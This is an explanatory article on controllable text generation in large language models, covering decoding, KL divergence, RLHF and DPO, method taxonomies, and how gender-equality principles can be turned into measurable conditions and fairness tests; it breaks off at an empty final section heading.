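# Controllable text generation in large language models and how outputs are held to stated principles

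## How a language model writes and what it means to control it

Controllable text generation is the set of methods for making a language model's output meet a given condition, called the control condition (C), while keeping the text fluent, useful and varied. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The control condition may be small and exact (use the word "tomato", stay under 200 words) or a quality such as politeness. It may also be a stated principle, meaning a norm in ordinary language that outputs are supposed to respect, such as "portray women and men as equally competent".

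### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models use tokens as their basic unit of text. Tokens are common words and fragments of rarer ones, and they can combine into words that never occurred in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using whole words. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, put no spaces between words, and the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, so no fixed list is complete. A vocabulary holds between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, as Aboulalaâ notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

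Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Always taking the most likely token gives generic, repetitive prose, while drawing from the unmodified probabilities produces too many odd word choices. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature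 of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

The probability of a whole text X, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these steps:

P(X) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 given "all", so the chance of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all possible texts. The base model is the model before anyone applies control to it, and the letter a stands for its distribution. It may already have had a good deal of training as an assistant. Aboulalaâ notes that a high probability means a passage is typical of the language, not that it is correct. A high probability doesn't make a passage fair either, since stereotypes are typical almost by definition.

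### Adding a condition

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define the task as drawing texts from P(X|C), the distribution of texts given the condition, instead of from P(X). The product keeps its form, except that C now stands behind the bar at every step. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), a study of how to keep a chatbot's language easy enough for learners, sets out one way to get there, by Bayes' rule:

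p(next token | text so far, C) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × P(C | text so far and next token)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must still be divided by their sum. The second factor is the probability that the finished text will meet the condition if this token comes next. In the example below, the text opens with "The nurse was", only three continuations are allowed, and C is "the text shows the nurse as competent". The numbers are invented.

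| Next token | Base probability | Chance that C will hold | Product | Probability given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| pretty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| skilled | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

"Skilled" becomes more likely than "kind", but "kind" stays quite likely because a text that starts with the nurse's kindness can still go on to her competence. The third column is the hard one to fill in because it requires predicting something about a text that does not exist yet.

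Measured probabilities shift in the same way when the context changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave the early model GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and found a probability of 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". Much of this pattern persists in later models. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compared "he", "she" and "they" across 60 occupations in ten open models. In most of the models, "she" was the most likely pronoun for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. But in one small model "he" was the most likely for every occupation, and in a larger model from the same family "she" was the most likely for nearly all of them, including engineers.

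A condition given only as context makes some outputs more likely but does not guarantee them. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, write 201 very short love stories about a nurse, and used three other language models to judge the nurse's gender. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one. When the story had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", the male score rose to 0.87. In some of the remaining stories, the man at the altar was someone else and the nurse was his bride. Conditioning on one attribute also makes others that the model associates with it more likely. The score for same-sex couples was 0.20 with this opening and 0.03 when the opening stopped before "his", though the prompt had not asked for same-sex couples.

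Liang and colleagues say that the text must be fluent, helpful and diverse as well as meet C. Their examples show that a method can easily meet one requirement and fail another. "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" is on topic but ungrammatical. "I can't answer", as a reply to an insult about a child, is harmless but unhelpful. Diversity is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a model that wrote the same positive sentence about every nurse would meet C each time. Loss of diversity is also a practical problem. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which training models to behave well made their output more alike.

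### Two measures of what control costs

Researchers express how far control has moved a model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a controlled distribution q and the base distribution a it is

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(x) × log( q(x) / a(x) )

The divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability over its old one. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that after mentioning a nurse, a model writes "she" with probability 0.9 and "he" with probability 0.1, which is roughly GPT-2's ratio. Moving to an even split gives a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Always writing "he" gives 2.30, while always writing "she" gives only 0.11, because the divergence is larger when the wanted outcome was rarer at the start. Swapping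 the two distributions in the formula also changes the result, which for the even split becomes 0.37. The formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a departure from good grammar can produce the same divergence as a departure from a stereotype.

Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency. It is the inverse of a text's probability, adjusted for length:

perplexity(X) = P(X)^(−1/n)

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though there had been four equally likely choices at each step. For the two tokens "all the" it is about 1.7. Researchers usually have a separate, fixed model score the controlled texts, and treat a low perplexity as a sign of natural prose. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Dull, repetitive text also gets a low perplexity because it is predictable.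 After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a seventh of the probability it gives "she", so a flawless sentence about a male nurse gets a higher perplexity than the same sentence about a woman.

### Where control can enter

The simplest place to put the condition is the prompt. Whoever runs a system can write it into a system prompt, a text that precedes everything the user types. The model then continues from both texts, and its parameters stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin mention a system prompt for Claude Opus 4 that ran to 1,700 words.

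Further training changes the model's parameters, so the condition no longer has to appear in the prompt. It requires data and computing power, and it affects every later output, including those nobody considered during training.

Between prompt and output, a language model computes long lists of numbers called internal states, and activation steering changes these states while the model writes. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) treats the internal state as the link between a condition and the text that should meet it. Once the state is fixed, the text no longer depends on the condition, and the difficulty is finding states that correspond to the condition. They do not always correspond as intended. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers increased the activity of a component of Claude 3 Sonnet that they had labelled "gender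 bias awareness" and had the model complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unmodified model had given both "she" and "he", but the modified model wrote "she" and "her", then added a comment on gender stereotypes.

A method can also change the probabilities for the next token, making some tokens more likely and others less likely or impossible, as in the nurse calculation. Such a method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and can be turned on for a single request.

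Filtering comes last. A program, a person or another language model checks each finished text and discards those that fail. This requires no access to the model's workings, but if one text in ten passes, each success takes ten attempts on average.

### Three kinds of further training

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect examples of the wanted output and continue the model's training on them. For each token in an example, the loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Aboulalaâ shows that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. The model therefore learns to imitate the whole collection, including its incidental features. If every nurse in a set of exemplary reference letters is a woman, the model learns that pattern too.

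Reinforcement learning replaces examples with a score, the reward. Writing down a formula for a good answer is hard, so developers usually learn the score from comparisons. *L23 post training lecture*, a set of Georgia Tech slides, has pairs like these: asked to explain gravity to a small child, one answer calls it a famous restaurant, the other says it pulls things toward each other, and a person marks the second as better. A reward model r learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, at a price for straying from the base model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ a), with π for the model in training.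 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution for a prompt x:

π(y | x) = a(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets the strength of control, and a smaller β makes it stronger. In the earlier two-option nurse example, suppose "he" has a reward of 1 and "she" has a reward of 0. The probability of "he" rises from 0.10 to 0.23 with β at 1, to 0.45 with β at 0.5, and to 0.86 with β at 0.25. As β falls, the probability passes through an even split without settling there, because the reward is higher for "he" and doesn't measure balance.

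A poorly trained reward model can spoil everything that follows, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Preference optimisation does without one. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which rests on a rearrangement of the solution above: the reward equals β × log(π/a) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels, and what remains goes straight into σ. The loss for one pair is

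L = −log σ( β × log( π(y⁺|x) / a(y⁺|x) ) − β × log( π(y⁻|x) / a(y⁻|x) ) )

The loss compares two ratios, each an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the base model, and falls as the preferred answer's ratio grows relative to the rejected one's. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If, with β at 1, the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss can also fall when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, with hardly any tuning. The paper left open how a model trained this way behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

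### Instructions, properties and principles

That open question matters more for some conditions than for others. It matters less when a user asks for a formal 150-word reference letter, because the instruction concerns one text and the user can read the result and ask again.

Tone is a property of the text that varies by degree and that a program can score. We cannot tell from the tone alone when it is desirable, and Liang and colleagues remark that no absolute standard makes a positive tone better than a neutral one.

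A principle such as "portray women and men as equally competent" applies to outputs that nobody has specified in advance. It covers a bedtime story, a performance review, a translation from a language without gendered pronouns, and uses its drafters never considered. Liang and colleagues distinguish explicit control, where the prompt states the requirement, from implicit control, where the text must meet a standard that no one has stated, and they count non-discrimination as implicit. A stated principle is partly explicit and partly implicit. Somebody has written it down, perhaps in a constitution, a document of principles for training or instructing a model, but the user who wants a letter about a nurse does not repeat it and may not know of it. The request may even conflict with the principle, by asking for praise of her warmth and leaving out her skill. The calculation for "The nurse was"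 assumed a number for how well each continuation would meet C. With a principle, someone must first decide what it requires in this particular letter, and two careful readers may decide differently.

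## What the surveys of the field cover and which limits they name

Most surveys of controllable text generation sort methods by where control enters the model. They include much less about where a condition comes from or how to interpret it. This gap matters much more when the condition is a principle than when it is a keyword.

### How the surveys divide the field

*A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022, last revised August 2023) describes a controlled system as an input, a process and an output, with the condition as part of the input. Conditions can be semantic (a topic or an emotion), structural (how the text is built) or lexical (words that must appear). The survey groups methods by how the control signal acts on an existing model. Fine-tuning adjusts some or all of the parameters. Retraining builds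 a model around the condition. CTRL, an early example, was trained on 140 gigabytes of text in which each passage began with a label for its domain, style or topic, so that typing the label later produced text of that kind. Post-processing leaves the parameters unchanged and acts while the model chooses tokens.

Lorandi and Belz classify methods by how developers implement control. The latest version of their grouping, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), has classes for training from scratch, fine-tuning, prompting, changing token probabilities, and hybrids of these. They also searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023 and found 110 that presented a new model or control method. The most common conditions in these papers were sentiment, topic and keywords. Anyone applying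 the methods to a norm therefore relies largely on evidence from simpler conditions.

Liang and colleagues group methods into six families. Retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning belong to the training stage. Prompt engineering, latent space manipulation (their term for activation steering and related methods) and decoding-time intervention belong to the inference stage, when the model generates text. They divide conditions into content (hard) control, which covers format, length and vocabulary, and attribute (soft) control, which covers safety, sentiment, style and topic. This is close to the distinction between a hard constraint, which a program can check as met or not met in a finished text, and a soft attribute, which comes in degrees and needs a score. The two distinctions do not fully match, since Liang and colleagues place the suitable use of headings under content control,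 although a program that can count headings cannot determine whether they suit the text.

*AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit, has a simpler scheme with four places to intervene: the input, the model's structure, its internal state and its output. The same method can land in quite different classes:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Lorandi and Belz | Liang and colleagues | *AI Steerability 360* |
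|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in plain words | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Prompt engineering | Input control |
| Further training on examples | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Structural control |
| Activation steering | No class of its own | No class of its own | Latent space manipulation | State control |
| Changing next-token probabilities | Post-processing | Changing token probabilities | Decoding-time intervention | Output control |

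Listing prompts under fine-tuning is the oddest choice, and Liang and colleagues criticise it. The classification reflects a period when researchers often trained prompts as strings of numbers.

Several newer surveys go deeper into one row of this table. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, cover methods that compare a model's internal states on contrasting inputs in order to find and edit its representation of a concept such as honesty. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) admits a method to this family only if it identifies such a representation after training, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, deal with decoding. One of their three groups is contrastive decoding, which computes the next-token probabilities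 as

softmax( z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

The scores z⁺ come from a model or prompt that favors the wanted kind of text, and the scores z⁻ come from one that does not. The strength of the control is set by α. If "skilled" scores 2 under a respectful prompt and 1 under a sexist one, an α of 1 raises its score to 3.

*When control meets large language models*, by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. It considers whether the available inputs can bring a given model to the wanted output at all, a question the other surveys hardly raise. *Text Generation*, by Becker, Wahle and colleagues, sorts 257 papers from 2017 to 2025 by task, such as translation or summarisation, and does not take control as its theme.

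### Association and cause

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A recent survey on controllable text generation* that existing methods mainly capture statistical associations in the training texts and do not account for causes. As remedies, they review separating attributes inside the model, using causal inference, adding knowledge and controlling several aspects together. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, had already linked the problem to gender stereotypes.

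An invented example shows how the stereotype gets in. In a collection of 100 biographies, half are of nurses and half of surgeons. Women are the subjects of 45 of the nurse biographies and 10 of the surgeon biographies. The texts describe 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons as caring, with no difference between women and men in the same profession. If a model learns these associations and the condition is "about a woman", it will describe its subject as caring with a probability of 0.69, against 0.27 for a man, simply because most of the women are nurses. Hu and Li propose to replace conditioning with intervention. In a simple case like this one the formula is

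P(X | do(C)) = Σ P(X | C, z) × P(z)

Here z is the profession, and each profession keeps its overall share of one half whichever sex C specifies. The probability of "caring" becomes 0.50 for both women and men. The calculation requires knowing the profession behind each text, and Hu and Li work on the practical case where only a small part of the data has profession labels. The calculation would not correct a tendency to call female nurses caring more often than male nurses, because that difference does not come from the mix of professions.

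### Explicit and implicit control

Besides non-discrimination, Liang and colleagues give a second example of implicit control, a customer service system that should always sound positive even though no customer asks it to. But the operator may well have typed "stay positive" into the system prompt, which makes the condition explicit for the model though still implicit for the customer. In other cases, the condition is absent from the model's input and can only have come from training.

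An operator can reword a norm stated in a system prompt and compare the model's letters with and without it. If the norm entered only through training, people have to work out from the outputs what the model has learned. Users are unlikely to notice a breach in either case. Someone who asks for a reference letter for a female nurse checks the name and the dates, and has no reason to compare the letter with the one a male colleague would have received.

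Zhang and colleagues cover only tasks with explicit conditions. Their list includes debiasing, with gender among the attributes to control. Debiasing fits because researchers have turned it into a task with a definite input and output, such as rewriting a biased text as an unbiased one. Someone has already decided which texts are biased before that task begins.

### Whether control is separate from knowledge

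Liang and colleagues describe control as orthogonal to a model's factual abilities. They count reasoning and problem-solving among those abilities, while control covers how the model presents information. This is plausible for tone, since a teacher can report the same exam results warmly or coldly.

A biography of Florence Nightingale is a harder case when it must be accurate and also respect the principle "portray women and men as equally competent". A text about her kindness to wounded soldiers in the Crimean War can be accurate in every sentence and still present her only as a carer. Changing the tone won't fix that. The text also needs to mention that she analysed army deaths statistically and used the results to press for sanitary reform, which a model can do only if it has that information. A model that lacks it may invent an achievement if it is strongly steered towards showing competence.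 A method that simply makes words such as "caring" less likely could instead remove a true and important part of her life.

The claim therefore holds for conditions on how a text is written, but not for conditions that affect which facts it contains. Liang and colleagues weaken it themselves by describing an ideal space in which sentiment, safety and fluency are separate dimensions, then later listing the separation of attributes as an unsolved problem. *Knowledge-guided diffusion for emotion and topic controllable text generation* gives emotional expressiveness and factual accuracy as an example of requirements that can conflict, but only to motivate a new method. A writer with enough facts about Nightingale to choose from can still satisfy both requirements, though this is much harder when the sources record little about a person.

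### The limits of 2024 and what has changed

Liang and colleagues name five limits: the text loses fluency and usefulness, several attributes are hard to control at once, some attributes cannot be separated from each other, decoding is slow, and control of content is imprecise.

Generation has become much faster. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that checks each candidate continuation by how well it predicts the original prompt, and it took about ten minutes to produce a seven-word rhyming poem. In speculative decoding, which *Beyond Tokens* covers at length, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in parallel. The sampling version speeds up generation without changing the large model's distribution. Activation steering can also add little computation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a vector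 to the internal states during the computation the model already performs, and reports steady shifts in behaviour in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But Bartoszcze and colleagues list extra computing time among the risks of such methods, and contrastive decoding needs two sets of scores for every token.

Control over the format of generated text has become more precise. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's introduction of structured outputs in August 2024 and Anthropic's in December 2025. This feature lets a developer specify a format, such as a form with fixed fields, and returns text that fits it. For other attributes, precision depends on the task and the model. In tests with *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring controllability, Google's small open model Gemma3-4B did well on string length but was poorly calibrated on formality, and larger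 models did better on length. A form with correctly filled fields for "strengths" and "weaknesses" can still be sexist, so these controls do little to hold outputs to a principle.

Fluency is now mainly a problem for particular methods. Liang and colleagues mention BERT (2018) and GPT-3 (2020) under this heading, but current models rarely write incoherent sentences when prompted normally. Activation steering can still damage the prose if the control strength is too high, as *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* warns. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that prompting performs as well as common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is measured as well as control.

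The gap between prompting and steering widens as requirements become more detailed. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested requirements at three levels of detail, from coarse to fine, on a nine-billion-parameter model. Prompting kept a combined score of around 3.0 at all three levels. The best steering method, which trains its vector on data, fell from 2.94 to 1.72, and a simpler method that takes the difference between two averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07. The tests covered personality, sentiment and features of language, so they are only indirect evidence about norms. But "equally competent" is a more detailed requirement than "positive", so the result counts in favour of writing it into the prompt.

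There has been less progress on inseparable attributes. The love stories about a nurse at the altar had more same-sex couples when the nurse was male, and the model that wrote them was released after much of the work that Liang and colleagues review. The same associations make it harder to control several attributes at once.

### When the condition is a norm

Liang and colleagues speak of "predefined control conditions", and the definition P(X|C) reflects this, since C is given before the calculation starts. This causes no problem for "mention tomatoes", because the instruction settles in advance which texts comply. A norm such as equal competence leaves more open. A publisher may have written it for job advertisements and then find the model applying it to a novel set in a hospital in 1850, where an accurate portrait of the period includes doctors who look down on nurses. Whether the norm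 forbids the doctors' opinions or only the narrator's agreement with them depends on what C means, which no method for sampling from P(X|C) can determine.

The definition also does not specify who sets condition C. The developer, the company that runs the service, the user and the legislature may all have views on how a text should portray women. Liang and colleagues classify compliance with laws and regulations as attribute control, along with politeness and Shakespearean style. This classification does not distinguish a request for politeness, which a user can waive, from a law, which a user cannot waive and which courts interpret when its meaning is in doubt.

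Conflicts between norms cause problems for the definition P(X|C) = P(X and C) / P(C). If C combines two norms that no text can satisfy together, P(C) is zero and P(X|C) is undefined. If a few strange texts satisfy both, the formula puts all the probability on them. A sensible person might prefer to relax one of the norms a little, but the formula does not indicate which one.

A defender of the surveys could reply that a norm becomes an ordinary condition once there is a test for it. "Positive sentiment" is also vague, and researchers made progress by adopting classifiers, programs trained to label texts as positive or negative. For equal competence, researchers could similarly write a scoring guide, train a classifier on examples or use another language model to judge outputs. All six families of methods would then apply. On this view, engineers are entitled to leave the content of norms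 to lawyers, ethicists and the public.

The methods need only a score, so a great deal depends on the test that produces it. Zhang and colleagues consider it relatively easy to check whether a text meets its condition, and think the main difficulty is judging its general quality. That seems optimistic even for sentiment. Lorandi and Belz point out that two classifiers can give very different results on the same texts, and when they re-evaluated twelve systems under equal conditions, most did worse than originally reported. When the condition is a norm, two tests may also give different results because they reflect different views of what the norm requires. For example, a test for equal competence that counts words of praise for skill would give equal marks to "she expertly arranges the flowers on the ward" and "he expertly runs the ward". Adopting that test means deciding that the principle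 covers praise but not the duties each person is given.

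## What a gender-equality principle can require of a text

Organisations mostly write gender-equality principles for governments or their own staff. These principles do not specify a control condition for a language model, so someone has to derive one. Several conditions can be derived from the same principle, and they differ in what they forbid and in how many texts a person must read to check them.

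### The official wording

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* on equality and artificial intelligence in March 2026. It asks governments to ensure "substantive equality", a legal term for equality in people's actual situation as well as in the rules, and it mentions positive action, meaning measures in favour of a disadvantaged group. Two of its provisions go beyond how a text describes people. One recognises that discrimination can occur "by proxy", through information that looks neutral but correlates with a characteristic such as sex. The other says that everyone should have equal opportunities to benefit from AI systems, which concerns the quality of the help they get. The gender chapter of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asks states to keep gender stereotypes out of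 AI systems and to correct those they find.

The United Nations gives its own staff more concrete advice. *Background and purpose*, an introduction to its language guides, defines gender-inclusive language as language that does not discriminate against a sex, social gender or gender identity and does not perpetuate stereotypes. The *Guidelines for gender-inclusive language in English* advise staff to write "humanity" instead of "mankind", and "Fathers care for their children" instead of "Fathers babysit their children". They also advise against calling one professor "Professor Smith" and the other "Madeline". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Guide* has the broader goal of a balanced and inclusive portrayal of women and men that takes context into account.

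### Six conditions

These texts support at least six conditions on a model's output.

| Condition | What must hold | What someone has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| No demeaning claims | No text asserts or takes for granted that women or men are inferior | One text |
| Neutral wording | No text marks gender where it is irrelevant | One text |
| Balanced portrayal | A text that describes both women and men gives them comparable attention, standing and credit | One text |
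| Equal representation | Women and men appear in set proportions, such as half each | A large set of texts |
| Gender swap | Changing only the gender in a prompt leaves everything relevant in the output unchanged | Outputs for pairs of prompts |
| Equal service | Users who write differently get equally good answers to the same request | Outputs for many users |

Neutral wording, balanced portrayal and the absence of demeaning claims are pointwise constraints, which every output must meet. Equal representation is a distributional constraint, which applies to the whole set of outputs. One biography of a male engineer is acceptable, but a hundred in a row violate equal representation. A set of biographies split equally between men and women can still fail on balanced portrayal if every woman's biography mentions her looks and no man's does.

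Neutral wording comes closest to a hard constraint, because a program can search for "mankind" or "manpower". Such a search would miss "Fathers babysit their children", because each word is harmless by itself. Context matters even for single words. The UN accepts "they" for one person in an email but advises against it in formal writing.

Neutral wording can also conflict with making women visible. The UN guide gives the example "All of the soldiers, both men and women", although "all of the soldiers" would be more neutral. It advises naming both sexes only where preconceptions may lead readers to overlook one. Whether "soldiers" complies therefore depends on what readers will picture, which can't be determined from the word alone.

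### A formal definition and its counterexample

Research on automated decisions has a principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, adapted it to text. A model M is fair if, for all prompts u and v,

d(u, v) ≥ |E[b(M(u))] − E[b(M(v))]|

Here b gives each text a bias score between 0 and 1, E is the average over the texts the model writes for a prompt, and d is the distance between the two prompts. The closer two prompts are, the closer their average bias scores must be. "She works as" and "He works as" differ in one word, so the model's completions of them should have similar average scores.

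Yeo and Chen tried this on GPT-2 and XLNet, another early model, using eight sentence openings and 25 completions of each. Their bias score measured how strongly a separate word model associated the job in each completion with women. For GPT-2, it averaged 0.083 after "She works as" and −0.006 after "He works as". Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 halves the difference, giving a gap of 0.044. The pair passes if the distance between the prompts is set at 0.05 but fails if it is set at 0.01. Setting the distance therefore requires the judgement about fairness, and Yeo and Chen acknowledge that a good general measure of it would be complicated to build.

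Yeo and Chen also point out that a model that writes the same sentence for every prompt is fair by this definition, since the two averages are identical. Such a model is useless, so they suggest making a model as useful as possible within the limits of fairness.

Requiring useful text does not solve the whole problem. A model that gives the same sentence for every prompt would pass even if that sentence insulted women, because the definition restricts differences in bias between prompts, not the amount of bias. Averages also hide variation. If every text about a man scores 0.5, while half the texts about women score 0 and the other half score 1, both averages are 0.5. The principle therefore needs a separate condition that bans demeaning claims.

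### Swapping the gender

The UN guide contains a swap test for human writers who are unsure about a sentence. They reverse the gender and check whether the meaning or emphasis changes, or whether the result sounds odd. "Women should not seek out leadership positions" fails the test. But the factual statement "British women could not vote in parliamentary elections in 1900" also fails, because the reversed sentence is false. An odd reversal is therefore a reason to look at a sentence again, but it does not prove that the sentence is sexist.

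With a language model, researchers can change the gender in the prompt and compare what comes out. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, express the requirement as

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

The prompts x and x′ are identical except for gender (or race, which the study also covers), and Y is the answer. H(Y) stands for what matters in the answer, namely its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Each possible value h of H(Y) should be about equally likely under both prompts, but names and pronouns may differ. This is stricter than requiring equal averages because it applies to the whole distribution of answers. Nobody has a general procedure for computing H, so Demir and colleagues use a reward model's score instead.

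Simpler substitutes miss more. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, swap eleven sets of pronouns, including "they" and newer forms such as "xe". In one of their measures, two outputs count as substantially different only if a numerical measure of similarity in meaning falls below 0.3. Two reference letters for the same job could easily pass even if one was admiring and the other patronising. Another measure changes the pronouns in 100 maths problems and compares the model's accuracy, with the score

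1 / (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies / their mean)

If a model solved 90% of the problems with one set of pronouns and 80% with another, its score for those two would be 0.94. If it solved only 10% with every set, it would get a perfect score of 1, much like the model with one sentence for every prompt.

The swap test also assumes that gender should make no difference to the answer. Demir and colleagues therefore label each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs as "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a correct response requires the demographic information, or "agnostic" if either kind of response is acceptable. Domain experts helped write the labelling rules, but Demir and colleagues concede that the labels contain contestable judgements about when gender or race should matter.

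Their experiments show that ordinary training can widen the gaps between groups. They fine-tuned a small open model on conversations that never mentioned a person, then applied reinforcement learning with invariant pairs. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. Part of the cause was the reward model, which tended to score an identical answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man than when it mentioned a woman.

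The most successful remedy was to rewrite answers about men as answers about women and vice versa, score both sets under the same prompt, and penalise the difference between their average scores. This slowed the growth of the gaps but did not prevent it. Another was to push the next-token probabilities under the two prompts closer together. This worked well on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, but in free text the model inserted short, unrequested demographic phrases.

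### When equal treatment means different answers

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has paid too little attention to cases where the answer should depend on the group. They reviewed 37 collections of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. Some group differences are factual. The US military draft, for example, has applied only to men. Others depend on values. Wang and colleagues hold that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise such differences.

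Eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell when to treat two groups differently. The correct answer distinguishes between the groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half. Four sets are descriptive. One question describes a shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads and asks which applicant it might turn away, one wearing a baseball cap or one wearing a hijab. The answer is the applicant in the cap, because US law requires reasonable accommodation of religion. The other four sets are normative and rest on stated values, such as that an assumption that matches a stereotype does more harm than one that doesn't.

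The difference awareness score is the share of correct answers among the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction. A second score, contextual awareness, divides the number of those correct answers by that same number plus the number of cases in which the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness. It scores 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, on contextual awareness because it also picks a group in the 1,000 cases where it should have treated the groups alike. Random guessing gives one third on both.

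Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

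In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a model from 2026. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule, so they had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering. One set of questions concerned whether Black or White Americans should get extra support to enter an occupation. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the last column is derived from the overall accuracy they report.

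| Prompt | Correct when one group should get support | Correct when neither should |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 76.8% | 44.0% |
| A request for an unbiased answer without stereotypes | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Two steps | 89.7% | 14.0% |
| Two steps, with the correct first step supplied | 91.6% | 80.2% |

Asking for an unbiased answer made the model choose "neither" almost every time, and the two-step prompt had nearly the opposite effect. Neither prompt helped the model tell the two kinds of question apart. It did well on both kinds only when the researchers told it whether group membership mattered, which an instruction such as "be unbiased" does not specify.

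The normative questions are open to dispute, since an opponent of affirmative action would reject some of the answers counted as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share. Wang and colleagues' scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, and Zhang and colleagues' support questions are about race, so neither study measures how models handle gender differences in particular.

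### Four hard cases

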